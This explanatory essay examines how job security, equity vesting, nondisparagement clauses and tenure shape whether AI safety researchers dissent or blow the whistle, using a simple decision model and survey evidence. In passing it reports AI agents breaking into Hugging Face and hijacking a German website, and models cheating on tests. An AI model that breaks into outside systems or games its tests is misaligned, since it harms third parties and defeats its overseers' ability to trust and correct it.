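# How job security affects whether AI safety researchers dissent and report problems

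## What can a safety researcher lose by speaking up, and whom can they tell?

AI safety researchers study, test and try to reduce the risks of AI systems. Many work for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for government institutes, for universities, or for nonprofits such as METR that test the labs' models. Part of the job is finding bad news, for instance that a model cheats on its tests or that users can get round a safeguard, and the organisation that pays for the work does not always welcome it.

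Dissent is open disagreement with an employer's decision, inside the organisation or in public. Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger that one learned about through work to someone who can act on it. For example, a researcher who argues in a launch meeting that a model is not ready is dissenting. Quietly sending a regulator proof that the company falsified a test is whistleblowing, even if the researcher never disagrees with anyone aloud.

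Dissenting or reporting a problem can bring retaliation: dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm that an employer does to someone because they spoke up. Retaliation can also silence people who fear they would be next, which is known as a chilling effect. In an October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI had left former colleagues afraid to speak. That is their side of a dispute, and OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

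It is hard to say how much of this silence comes from insecure jobs, because few studies examine safety researchers directly. Most of the evidence is about academics and employees in other industries.

### Why outsiders depend on people inside the labs

AI labs deliberately disclose most of what the public knows about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. Disclosure by employees is the exception. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), current and former lab staff complained that companies knew a great deal about their systems' weaknesses but had only weak obligations to tell governments about them.

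Those obligations have grown since 2024. California and New York now require some reports to regulators about *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the lab that built it. But internal deployment is still hard for outsiders to observe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a field with no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models.

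This matters more as the gap between internal and public models widens. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Readers cannot tell how typical those sources are, and the sources disagreed. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Still, an outside tester could not have learned any of this by examining the products on sale.

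Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped to build a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. They imagine a company that finds in internal tests that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are flimsy, then misrepresents the test results in public. Only someone who had seen the results could know that the public statement was false.

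The public also learns about AI incidents from people outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. An earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a German website, came to light through outside research and two people familiar with the matter, according to CP24's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). The victim or an outside investigator may notice when a system damages somebody else's computers, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a skipped test or an overruled warning, so the public depends most on employees to report failures of this sort.

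### Four ways of speaking up

The most ordinary way to speak up is to argue at work, in a meeting or in comments on a launch plan. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) steers safety concerns towards these channels, saying that resolving them takes a lot of context. Arguing this way doesn't breach confidentiality or require a form. The penalty is usually subtle, perhaps a weaker performance review or a duller project. OpenAI counts isolating someone or singling them out as retaliation, but it exempts "honest feedback or performance management", and a bad review for arguing too much can look very like one for poor work.

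A formal report creates a record, which may later help a researcher show that punishment followed a complaint. Unless the report is anonymous, the company can also see who raised the concern, and in a team of five even an anonymous author may soon be identified. At OpenAI, staff can escalate a safety concern to the compliance department or use an anonymous reporting line. The compliance department then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the matter to more senior staff or conclude that those people have already settled it. The process may therefore not help a researcher who thinks that well-informed executives made a dangerous choice.

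People who formally report problems risk retaliation. AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, cites research by Kohn and others in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that going to a regulator is safer, because if most people who report anything start inside the company, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even when each route is equally dangerous.

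Researchers who report a problem outside the company may be better protected if they tell a regulator than if they tell a journalist. A report to a regulator may be a *protected disclosure*, which means the law forbids retaliation for it. OpenAI's policy also states that staff may report to outside authorities without notifying the company first, but it lists media leaks as misconduct. Even in the European Union, the law protects disclosure to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report brought no action in time. A leaker who stays anonymous may avoid punishment altogether, but then readers cannot judge how much the source knew.

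The last option is to leave and then criticise. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The company can no longer stop a former employee's salary, but the person may still have shares to lose, and the agreements they signed can outlast the job. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly because the field moves so fast.

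These boundaries are not always clear. Two people still employed at Anthropic answered Coxon's posts in agreement, so people do not always resign before criticizing publicly. Some safety jobs also consist partly of talking to outsiders. Korbak, for example, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues maintain that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs, but OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

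### Whom a researcher can tell

A researcher inside a lab normally first tells a manager, who can change a test plan or delay a piece of work. The researcher can also go to the human resources, legal or compliance department. Larger safety questions may reach senior executives or a committee of the board of directors. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its board-level Safety and Security Committee, and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI asks contractors to report suspected misconduct to their primary employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

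Researchers can also report problems to regulators and law enforcement agencies, which can investigate, and sometimes impose penalties, where a law gives them the power. California's attorney general runs a hotline that accepts reports about breaches of the state's frontier AI law and about potentially catastrophic safety problems.

Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but they cannot order a lab to repeat a test. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in written testimony that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. In October 2026, the speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify while the council was considering AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

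Journalists have no formal power over a lab, but they can reach everyone else on the list at once, including colleagues who thought they were the only ones worried. Hilton and colleagues also wanted an anonymous way to report to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Outside evaluators such as METR have the expertise, but they depend on the labs for access.

### What there is to lose

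The most obvious thing a researcher can lose is their salary, and some posts are easier to lose than others. Most US employees work *at will*, meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A lab can tell an engineer that her manager has lost confidence in her and end her job the same day. According to AIWI, contract terms that preserve employers' freedom to dismiss staff this way are standard across US technology companies.

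A *fixed-term contract* ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. If a fellow's contract runs from January to June, the organisation can let it expire without dismissing the fellow or giving a reason. *Tenure* is close to the opposite. A university can end a tenured academic post only for stated causes and after a set procedure, so a dean who dislikes a professor's article cannot simply stop the professor's pay.

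Labs also pay people partly in shares, and how many an employee keeps depends on when she leaves. Shares *vest* when they become the employee's own. The first vesting date is called the *cliff*, and anyone who leaves before it keeps none. Suppose a lab promises a new researcher 4,800 shares over four years, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months she owns 1,200 shares, and she gains 100 more each month after that. If the lab dismisses her after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 shares and forfeits the other 1,800.

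Vested shares are normally safe, but a contract can put them at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo could have lost nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That agreement contained a *nondisparagement* clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. Someone bound by such a clause may not call the company's published safety report shoddy. A *confidentiality agreement*, a promise not to reveal private information, would stop the same person from describing an unpublished test but not from criticising the published report. Bullock and Arnold note that both are common in the technology industry, and that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage whistleblowers even if the suit might not succeed.

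A foreign researcher who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone in the US on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

References matter because researchers move among a small number of employers, and a researcher's next manager may well know the last one. Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic, Wang from the UK government's AI institute and Balesni from the nonprofit Apollo Research. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

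The loss most specific to safety researchers is access to the newest models and to the computing power and internal records they need to study how those models misbehave. After leaving a company, they can study only what it releases or agrees to share. Some may reasonably conclude that they can do more good by staying and keeping quiet, so their silence may not come only from fear of losing income.

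*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. The survey is weak evidence about safety researchers because it covered AI workers in general and asked about capability and accuracy concerns as well as safety. Still, it suggests that AI workers worry about their reputation about as much as their equity. AIWI has designed a survey limited to staff at six frontier labs, which should be more relevant to safety researchers.

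### How the posts compare

Terms vary between countries and employers, so the table gives common patterns.

| Post | How the job can end | At stake besides salary | Usual limits on speech | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee in the US | At will, at any time | Unvested shares, sometimes a visa | Confidentiality agreement, sometimes nondisparagement | Direct, within the person's role |
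| Contractor or fellow | On a set date, or sooner if the contract allows | Renewal or a permanent job offer | Confidentiality agreement | Limited to the project |
| Government institute researcher | Under civil service rules, or when a fixed term ends | Pension, security clearance | Official secrecy and civil service rules | By agreement with each lab |
| Tenured professor | For stated causes, after a set procedure | Grants, industry partnerships | Few, apart from agreements signed for a project | Usually none |

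The people with the strongest legal protection tend to know the least about unreleased systems. Bommasani and colleagues find that whistleblower law generally protects public employees better than private ones, although private companies build most general-purpose models. US federal employees, for example, are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody broke a law. Bommasani and colleagues leave legislators to decide whether protection should extend to contractors, noting that wider coverage may require companies to set up extra reporting channels.

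Tenured professors still depend on the labs for access to their models. Many companies' terms of service restrict independent safety research, and a company can close the account of a researcher who exposes a flaw. A professor who loses access this way keeps their salary but may be unable to continue testing.

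## How could job security change the decision to speak?

A researcher who has found a problem can weigh what speaking up might achieve against what it might cost her. In the simplest version of this decision, she speaks if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *L* + *c*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and *B* is the value she puts on that change. The chance of retaliation is *q*, and *L* is what she loses if she faces it. The burden she bears whatever happens is *c*, such as a weekend spent writing the report or a tense month with her manager.

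*B* is the most she would give up to see the change happen, so it doesn't have to be money she receives. Both *p* and *q* measure the difference that her speaking makes. If a colleague is going to raise the same problem tomorrow, her *p* is close to zero even if the lab will fix it. If the company is about to close her team anyway, *q* includes only the risk that speaking adds.

### A worked example

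All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher wants her lab to repeat a safety test before a launch. She would give up $1 million for that, and for her the time and strain of raising it are equivalent to losing $50,000. If the lab dismisses her, she loses $200,000 of pay while she looks for work and $1.8 million of unvested shares, so *L* is $2 million. With a 30% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $600,000. Adding the $50,000 brings the total to $650,000, so she speaks only if she thinks she has more than a 65% chance of getting the test repeated.

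| Situation | *q* | *L* | Expected loss (*q* × *L*) | She speaks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, shares unvested | 0.30 | $2.0 million | $600,000 | 65% |
| Protection, shares unvested | 0.05 | $2.0 million | $100,000 | 15% |
| No protection, shares vested | 0.30 | $0.2 million | $60,000 | 11% |
| Protection, shares vested | 0.05 | $0.2 million | $10,000 | 6% |

Because *q* and *L* are multiplied, reducing one has less effect when the other is small. Protection from dismissal saves this researcher $500,000 in expected losses before her shares vest, but only $50,000 afterwards. A law that provides this protection might therefore make a large difference at a lab that pays mostly in shares, even if it makes little difference at a company that pays in cash.

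The calculation counts a 30% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $600,000. Most people would prefer the certain loss, especially if the shares are most of what they own, so the example probably understates how much the risk deters her.

The calculation also includes only dismissal. A lab insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using the official channels. If our researcher also faces a 50% chance of a bad review that costs her a $60,000 bonus, her expected loss rises by $30,000, and a rule against unfair dismissal would not reduce that added loss. Whistleblowers can also face non-financial harm. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looked at whistleblowers from a number of industries and found that four of the 30 had received death threats.

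### What each arrangement changes

Tenure lowers *q*, though a professor may still lose an industry grant over a critical article. A fixed-term contract raises *q*, but its effect on *L* is less clear. A fellow with two months left has little salary to lose but may be counting on a permanent offer.

Unvested shares raise *L*, but the effect shrinks as each batch vests. A nondisparagement agreement raises *q*, even for people who have left. Whistleblower law should lower *q* if employers fear the penalties, and it can lower *L* if it lets courts award back pay. Some countries and industries also have a central office that investigates tips and pays or protects the people who bring them. A payment increases what the whistleblower gains, and an office that can investigate for itself may also raise *p*.

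Companies can try to lower *q* themselves, as OpenAI has with its ban on retaliation and its anonymous reporting line. Such measures only help if staff trust them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

Outside reviewers may also make speaking up easier. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent reviewers check whether a lab follows its own safety rules, in some versions by interviewing staff. They note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with upper management. Answering a question is probably also easier for an employee than starting an argument, so *c* falls. But Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a difficulty,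 and it seems likely wherever staff suspect that the company will find out who said what.

No one at a lab knows the value of *q*, so staff have to guess it from what happens to other people. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, their colleagues' guesses depended on whose account they believed. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts. A colleague who believed them would consider any criticism riskier, while one who accepted OpenAI's account might just become more careful with documents.

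A dismissal can also lower *p*. Ercole (2026) built a mathematical model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*. In the model, staff who see managers punish a whistleblower become more confident that managers will reject the next report too. They then have more reason to keep quiet, because they expect a report to bring more punishment and achieve less.

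### Leaving instead of speaking

The model so far doesn't include the option of resigning quietly. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. *Exit* means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. *Voice* means complaining in the hope that things will improve. *Loyalty* is an attachment that makes leaving harder, and it can keep people around long enough to try voice.

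Suppose a rival lab offers our researcher a job. She would now lose very little pay if she were dismissed, and the rival might replace some of her shares, so *L* falls. Her managers also have a reason to listen to her if they want to keep her, so *p* may rise. Both changes should make her more willing to speak.

However, the offer also makes it easy to leave. If she was troubled by having to work on a launch she distrusted, resigning will certainly solve her problem, while arguing might not. She may also suspect that her new employer would rather not hire someone known for attacking their last employer. The offer is therefore more likely to lead her to speak up if she wants the lab to change, and to resign quietly if she mainly wants to work somewhere else.

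A lab learns very little from a quiet resignation. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman contrasted the rich detail people supply when they complain with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Managers may not notice that anyone is unhappy. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move between equally bad suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Something similar could happen if worried researchers move among a few labs, each with a steady supply of applicants.

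Hirschman expected people to complain more when the public interest is at stake. If a food starts to taste worse, customers stop buying it, but if it becomes a health hazard, they protest. By this reasoning, we would expect people to speak up about AI safety. But everyone benefits if a protest works, including those who stayed silent, so each person is tempted to wait for someone else. If all five members of a team know about a skipped test, each may wait for another to report it.

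Sometimes, though, people come to value taking part for its own sake. Hirschman had in mind the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970, when people wanted to do something they normally treat as a chore. In the model, *c* turns negative, so a researcher who would be ashamed to stay silent may speak even though she doubts that it will work. This may partly explain why some people resign and criticise at the same time. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that some experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were quitting in protest or going public, and Coxon did both in September.

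Unvested shares give a researcher a reason to stay silent, because she loses them if she resigns and also if the lab dismisses her for complaining. This complicates Hirschman's point that complaining becomes relatively more attractive when leaving is harder. For example, a firm that has spent years training a specialised supplier will argue with it before switching to another. By the same logic, a researcher with a lot of unvested stock should argue more, but this doesn't account for the risk of dismissal.

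*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman that is partly about public goods, predicts that leaders will respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy, and also when it is impossible, because people who are stuck have a reason to organise. It predicts that leaders will be less responsive when leaving is possible but difficult. Researchers who could leave only by giving up a fortune may be in this position, although a lab, unlike a public service, can expel its critics.

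### Silence because nothing would change

Many employees stay silent because they expect to be ignored, rather than out of fear. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes researchers who reported that, in a 2009 US survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas at work because raising them seemed futile, while 20% said they had done so because they feared personal consequences. The same researchers found that, in a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for not taking ideas to a direct supervisor.

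These figures cover ideas for improvement as well as problems. Suggesting a better filing system is much less risky than reporting a falsified test, so fear may play a larger part when the subject is safety. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that their boss never listens than that they are afraid of her.

Fear and resignation often occur together. *Sounds of Silence* describes employees who hold back concerns because they tend to expect both that they will be punished for speaking and that nothing will change. Researchers can still measure the two motives separately. A questionnaire that Knoll and colleagues tested on more than 8,000 people in 33 countries distinguishes silence out of fear from silence out of resignation. It also covers people who keep quiet to protect others and people who keep quiet for selfish reasons.

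Some evidence suggests that both motives are present at AI labs. In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, current and former staff suspected that reports would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. An advocacy group collected these interviews, so they may over-represent people with complaints. Among the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of cases. But all 30 spoke up, so the sample excludes people whom these worries kept silent.

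Job security will have little effect if researchers stay silent mainly because they expect speaking up to change nothing. In the worked example, a researcher with full protection and vested shares still needs at least a 6% chance of success before she speaks, because speaking takes time and causes strain. If she puts her chances at 2%, she stays silent even with full protection.

Ercole reaches the same result more formally. In that model punishment follows only if managers reject the report, and a person speaks if the chance that they uphold it is greater than

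(*P* + *c*) / (*B* + *P*)

where *P* is the punishment. Putting in the invented figures above, with *P* equal to the whole of *L*, the researcher needs a chance of about 68% while her shares are unvested and about 21% once they have vested. If rejection is certain and speaking has any cost at all, silence is always her best choice.

Protection can lead to more reports without more action, because it doesn't make colleagues support the person who reports. Ercole argues that colleagues often hold back because giving evidence draws attention to their own conduct. At a lab, an engineer who signed off on a flawed test would have to explain why. Ercole suggests an amnesty for such colleagues, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. The argument is theoretical and illustrated with hospital scandals, and labs may differ from hospitals in ways that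 matter. Still, it is a reason to count how many reports lead to a proper investigation, as well as how many people report.

Employees may be too pessimistic about being heard. AIWI looked at six named whistleblowers in technology and AI and found that in every case the company changed something afterwards. For example, Shane Jones complained that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft later updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. Complaints that achieve nothing are less likely to become famous, so these six cases are weak evidence about the average complaint. A small fix may also fall well short of the change the person wanted.

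### Cautious people may choose secure jobs

Secure and insecure jobs may attract different people. Someone who dislikes risk may look for a permanent government job, while someone who enjoys conflict may join a start-up. So if a study found that people in secure jobs spoke up less, that would not show that security makes people quiet.

In another invented example, cautious people speak up 10% of the time in insecure jobs and 20% of the time in secure ones. Bold people speak up 40% of the time in insecure jobs and 60% in secure ones. Security makes both groups more outspoken. But if 80 of every 100 people in secure jobs are cautious, and 80 of every 100 in insecure jobs are bold, then 28 of every 100 people speak up in secure jobs and 34 of every 100 in insecure ones. Comparing only these totals would wrongly suggest that security makes people less likely to speak up.

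The bias can also run the other way, because people who already want to criticise powerful companies may seek tenured posts so that they can do it safely. This would make tenure look more effective than it is. If outspoken staff resign or lose their jobs, those who remain at a lab will also seem timid, however secure their contracts are. It is more informative to follow the same people before and after their security changes, for example when they receive tenure or when a large block of shares vests. Even then, people may change for other reasons as they get older and more senior.

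### Risky warnings may carry more weight

In the model, *p* does not depend on *L*, but a listener may take a warning more seriously because the speaker had a lot to lose. When speaking costs the researcher in the example an expected $650,000, only someone who cares a great deal and expects to make a difference will do it. If protection cuts that cost to $60,000, people with milder worries will speak too. Journalists and legislators who cannot check the evidence may then give each warning less weight, which would lower *p* and undo part of the benefit of protection. Economists have used models and experiments to study the separate question of whether protection also brings more false reports.

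Taking a risk shows that people are sincere, but they can still be wrong. The size of the sacrifice also depends on who makes it, since losing $2 million matters less to someone who already has $20 million. Outsiders often cannot see what a dissenter gave up. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement became public, along with the sum at stake, but a researcher who loses a promotion after arguing in a meeting gets no extra credibility from the loss.

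This drawback of job security should matter most when listeners can't check what the speaker says. A regulator who can demand the test records, for example, doesn't need to know what the researcher risked by mentioning them.

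## Does tenure make academics speak more freely?

Tenured professors have some of the most secure jobs in research, so if protection from dismissal makes people more outspoken, we should see it among them. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect by asking professors how they or their colleagues behave. The answers suggest that tenure helps, but less than its founders hoped.

### The argument for tenure

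Before 1915, American university presidents and trustees readily fired senior professors who took unpopular positions on the issues of the day, according to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (Brown and Kurland, 1990). That year the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) called for permanent posts for professors who had served ten years. In 1940 the AAUP and an association of colleges agreed on a Statement of Principles, which cut the maximum probation to seven years. Hundreds of colleges and universities have since adopted the statement, often word for word.

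The 1940 Statement describes tenure as a means to freedom in teaching, research and activities outside the university, and to enough economic security to attract able people. Benjamin (2010) explains in *The Eroding Foundations of Academic Freedom and Professional Integrity* that the Statement starts from the claim that universities exist for the common good, which depends on a "free search for truth". If a chemist can lose her job for finding that a local factory poisons the river, the town may never hear about it. The same argument could apply to someone whose job is to find out whether an AI model is dangerous.

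A university has to prove its case to dismiss a tenured professor. In 1973 a national commission recommended allowing dismissal on only three grounds, none of which is expressing unpopular opinions: incompetence or dishonesty in teaching or research, serious neglect of duty, and personal conduct that badly impairs a professor's work.

Brown and Kurland, who both held posts at the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), thought tenure obviously protects speech, because people speak more freely when they are hard to punish. But their own historical account includes some large exceptions. During the First World War, universities dismissed critics of the war and the AAUP condoned it. In the McCarthy era, some people argued that a communist professor could not honestly believe what he taught, so his politics amounted to "dishonesty". Tenure may therefore fail to protect speech when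 universities are under the most pressure.

Even where tenure does prevent punishment, professors may not use the freedom it gives them.

### What professors expect of one another

In *Is tenure justified?*, Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2007) surveyed 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked institutions. They asked how colleagues would typically respond to dilemmas about teaching, research and wrongdoing. The dilemmas included whether to insist on teaching a course that the rest of the department disliked, whether to publish controversial findings, and whether to report a colleague who had misused grant money or had an inappropriate relationship with a student.

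American academics usually start as assistant professors without tenure. Most become associate professors when they receive it, and some later become full professors. Respondents expected tenured associate professors to behave more like untenured assistant professors than like full professors. In a summary quoted in *Even With Tenure, Profs Pissing Their Pants* (Soltan, 2007), two of the researchers report that the largest increase in boldness came with promotion to full professor, usually 12 to 20 years after the doctorate. If tenure is what frees people to speak, the largest increase should have come between assistant and associate professor.

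Ceci and Williams blamed the promotion system. An associate professor no longer has to worry much about dismissal but still wants to be promoted, which depends on the goodwill of senior colleagues. Fuller, of the University of Warwick, partly blamed the long probation that American academics serve under their colleagues' tight control. Someone who has spent years learning not to annoy people may remain cautious after getting tenure.

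Soltan argued more bluntly that timid people choose academic careers because they want lifetime security, which is another example of the selection problem. If so, changing the promotion rules would do little to make academics more outspoken. Associate professors who have given up on promotion should be as outspoken as full professors if Ceci and Williams are right. The survey can't show which explanation is correct, and full professors also differ from associates in age and reputation.

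A bigger weakness is that Ceci and colleagues measured how professors expected people to act, not how anyone acted. Their summary sometimes blurs the difference, as when they write that tenure "was not associated with a greater willingness to speak one's mind". Few respondents are likely to have seen many colleagues discover a fraud, so they had to guess, and they may simply have assumed that full professors are fearless.

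These guesses may be unreliable, because respondents at every rank thought others would be bolder than themselves. They either overestimated their colleagues or underestimated themselves. Overestimating colleagues could itself keep people quiet, since each may wait for someone bolder to report the missing grant money.

Billings (2007), an anthropologist who had helped defend academics by invoking tenure, accepted the findings but noted that few of those cases resembled the ones in the survey. A survey question about the typical colleague may miss the people whom tenure helps most. If tenure led two professors in a hundred to publish something they would otherwise have buried, the public would learn two things it would not have known, even though the other 98 professors would be as timid as before.

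Ceci and Williams conceded that tenure protects the few who most need it, but doubted that it was the most efficient way to protect them. In *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), a reply to their critics, Ceci and colleagues maintained that tenure has many important benefits but does not foster academic freedom. Predictions about typical colleagues don't justify so strong a conclusion, but the results do suggest that protection from dismissal has a limited effect on people who still depend on their colleagues for advancement.

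### How many professors hold back?

Two large surveys from 2024 asked academics about their own experience. The AAUP and the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) conducted the first with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The sample covered all ranks and disciplines at two-year and four-year institutions, according to AAC&U's *Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse*. Higher Ed Dive reported that 36.3% of the roughly 8,500 respondents occasionally or often felt restricted in what they could say in faculty and department meetings.

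The researchers sorted respondents by how much job security and influence they had. In the top group, 78% had tenure. In the bottom group, 90% were off the tenure track or worked somewhere that didn't offer it. In the top group, 19% said the faculty did the most to protect academic freedom at their college, compared with 12% of everyone else. We can learn little about tenure from this gap. People were placed in the top group partly for their influence, so we would expect them to think that faculty have more power. They were also older and more often white, male and US citizens. And people can believe that the faculty protects academic freedom without saying anything risky themselves.

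The other survey covered self-censorship more directly. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024), a report for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, surveyed 6,269 faculty at 55 US universities. Some 35% said they had recently toned down something they wrote for fear of controversy. When asked about losing their jobs because someone misunderstood something they had said or done, 23% were somewhat or very worried, and 62% were not too worried or not worried at all.

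Faculty without tenure were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting that Honeycutt asked about, from choosing research topics to posting online. They were also more likely to hide their political views to keep their jobs. One Cornell professor recalled a senior colleague advising them after a faculty meeting to stay quiet because their tenure vote was coming up.

But many tenured professors hold back too. About 56% of respondents said they were likely to censor themselves in emails, on social media or elsewhere online. Roughly 64% were associate professors or above, and most people at those ranks have tenure. Even if all the junior respondents said this, about three in ten of the senior ones must have said it too to reach 56%. The true share is probably higher, since some junior staff surely speak freely.

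Honeycutt suggests that many tenured professors don't believe their universities would honour their tenure if they offended the wrong people. The AAC&U survey fits this explanation, since only 28.3% of its respondents thought most of their administrators would defend them in a public controversy. But some tenured professors may fear something other than dismissal. In Honeycutt's survey, 27% censored themselves at least a couple of times a week when talking to other faculty, and 26% when talking to administrators. Colleagues can't fire a professor, but they can vote against a promotion or stop inviting someone to collaborate. A Columbia professor feared discipline less than being "placed on a blacklist".

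Faculty on the same terms of employment also differ a great deal in how freely they speak. Among conservative faculty, 55% at least occasionally hid their politics to keep their jobs, compared with 17% of liberals. Honeycutt found that most faculty thought a liberal would fit well in their department, but only a fifth thought a conservative would. People seem to worry more about their jobs when they disagree with their colleagues.

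Selection may also explain part of the gap between tenured and untenured staff. The comparison overstates tenure's effect if confident people are more likely both to win tenure and to speak up, but understates it if departments deny tenure to people who cause trouble.

### Is it worse than the 1950s?

Honeycutt also compares the 35% who had toned down their writing with the 9% who said they had when asked the same question at the end of the McCarthy era. The key findings describe that 9% as "faculty", but the earlier survey covered only social scientists. Honeycutt's respondents came from every field that teaches undergraduates, and only about a quarter were social scientists.

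Another problem is that only 5.57% of the 112,510 people Honeycutt invited took part, and those who had felt silenced may have been keener to answer a survey about free speech. For this bias to explain the whole gap, only 9% of those invited, or about 10,100 people, would really have toned down their writing. The 1,746 people who said they had done so would be 17% of that group, whereas about 3% of everyone else answered the question. Academics who had toned down their writing would therefore have to be more than five times as likely to answer as those who had not. That is a large difference, but it is possible when the response rate is so low.

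Respondents may also understand the question differently now. In 1955, "too much controversy" might have meant an angry letter or a loyalty investigation, while today it might include a week of abuse on social media. Someone who softens a sentence to avoid online abuse may not fear for their job. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that academics now edit themselves more, but poor evidence that they are in more danger of dismissal.

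### Do tenured professors overestimate the danger?

Burgess (2025) argues in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think* that academics are far more afraid than they need to be, citing a FIRE survey in which self-censorship is much more common than punishment.

| Activity | Likely to self-censor | Ever threatened with discipline, but not disciplined | Ever disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (choice of topics) | 20% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
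| Teaching | 42% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Speaking or writing for the public | 41% | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Some of the discipline in these figures may have had nothing to do with opinions, since the survey didn't ask for the reason.

Burgess also examined FIRE's database of campaigns against academics for what they said. For 2023 and 2024, it lists 48 people who lost a job or a job offer. Burgess reviewed the cases of the 13 who had tenure. Three had resigned without any reported formal sanction, and three had lost offers from other universities but kept their existing posts. Of the other seven, six had been fired and one had retired under pressure. Two of these seven cases had no obvious connection to protected speech, and a third concerned a professor who had acted in adult films. Only the remaining four professors plausibly lost their posts over political speech, and some of the universities dispute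 this.

The risk looks tiny relative to the number of tenured professors. The US has about half a million full-time faculty, and if four in ten have tenure, as Benjamin's figures for 2007 suggest, around 200,000 are tenured. Seven departures in two years is less than one per 50,000 tenured professors a year. The database surely misses cases that never became public, but it would have to miss a great many for dismissal to be common.

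However, dismissals might also be rare because few academics say anything risky. Suppose a university has 1,000 tenured professors, only ten of whom ever criticise its largest donor. If it forces out two of those ten, it has punished 0.2% of its professors but 20% of the donor's critics. A professor deciding whether to criticise the donor should judge the risk by the 20%. Burgess's figures can't rule out this explanation, because nobody counts how many risky statements academics make.

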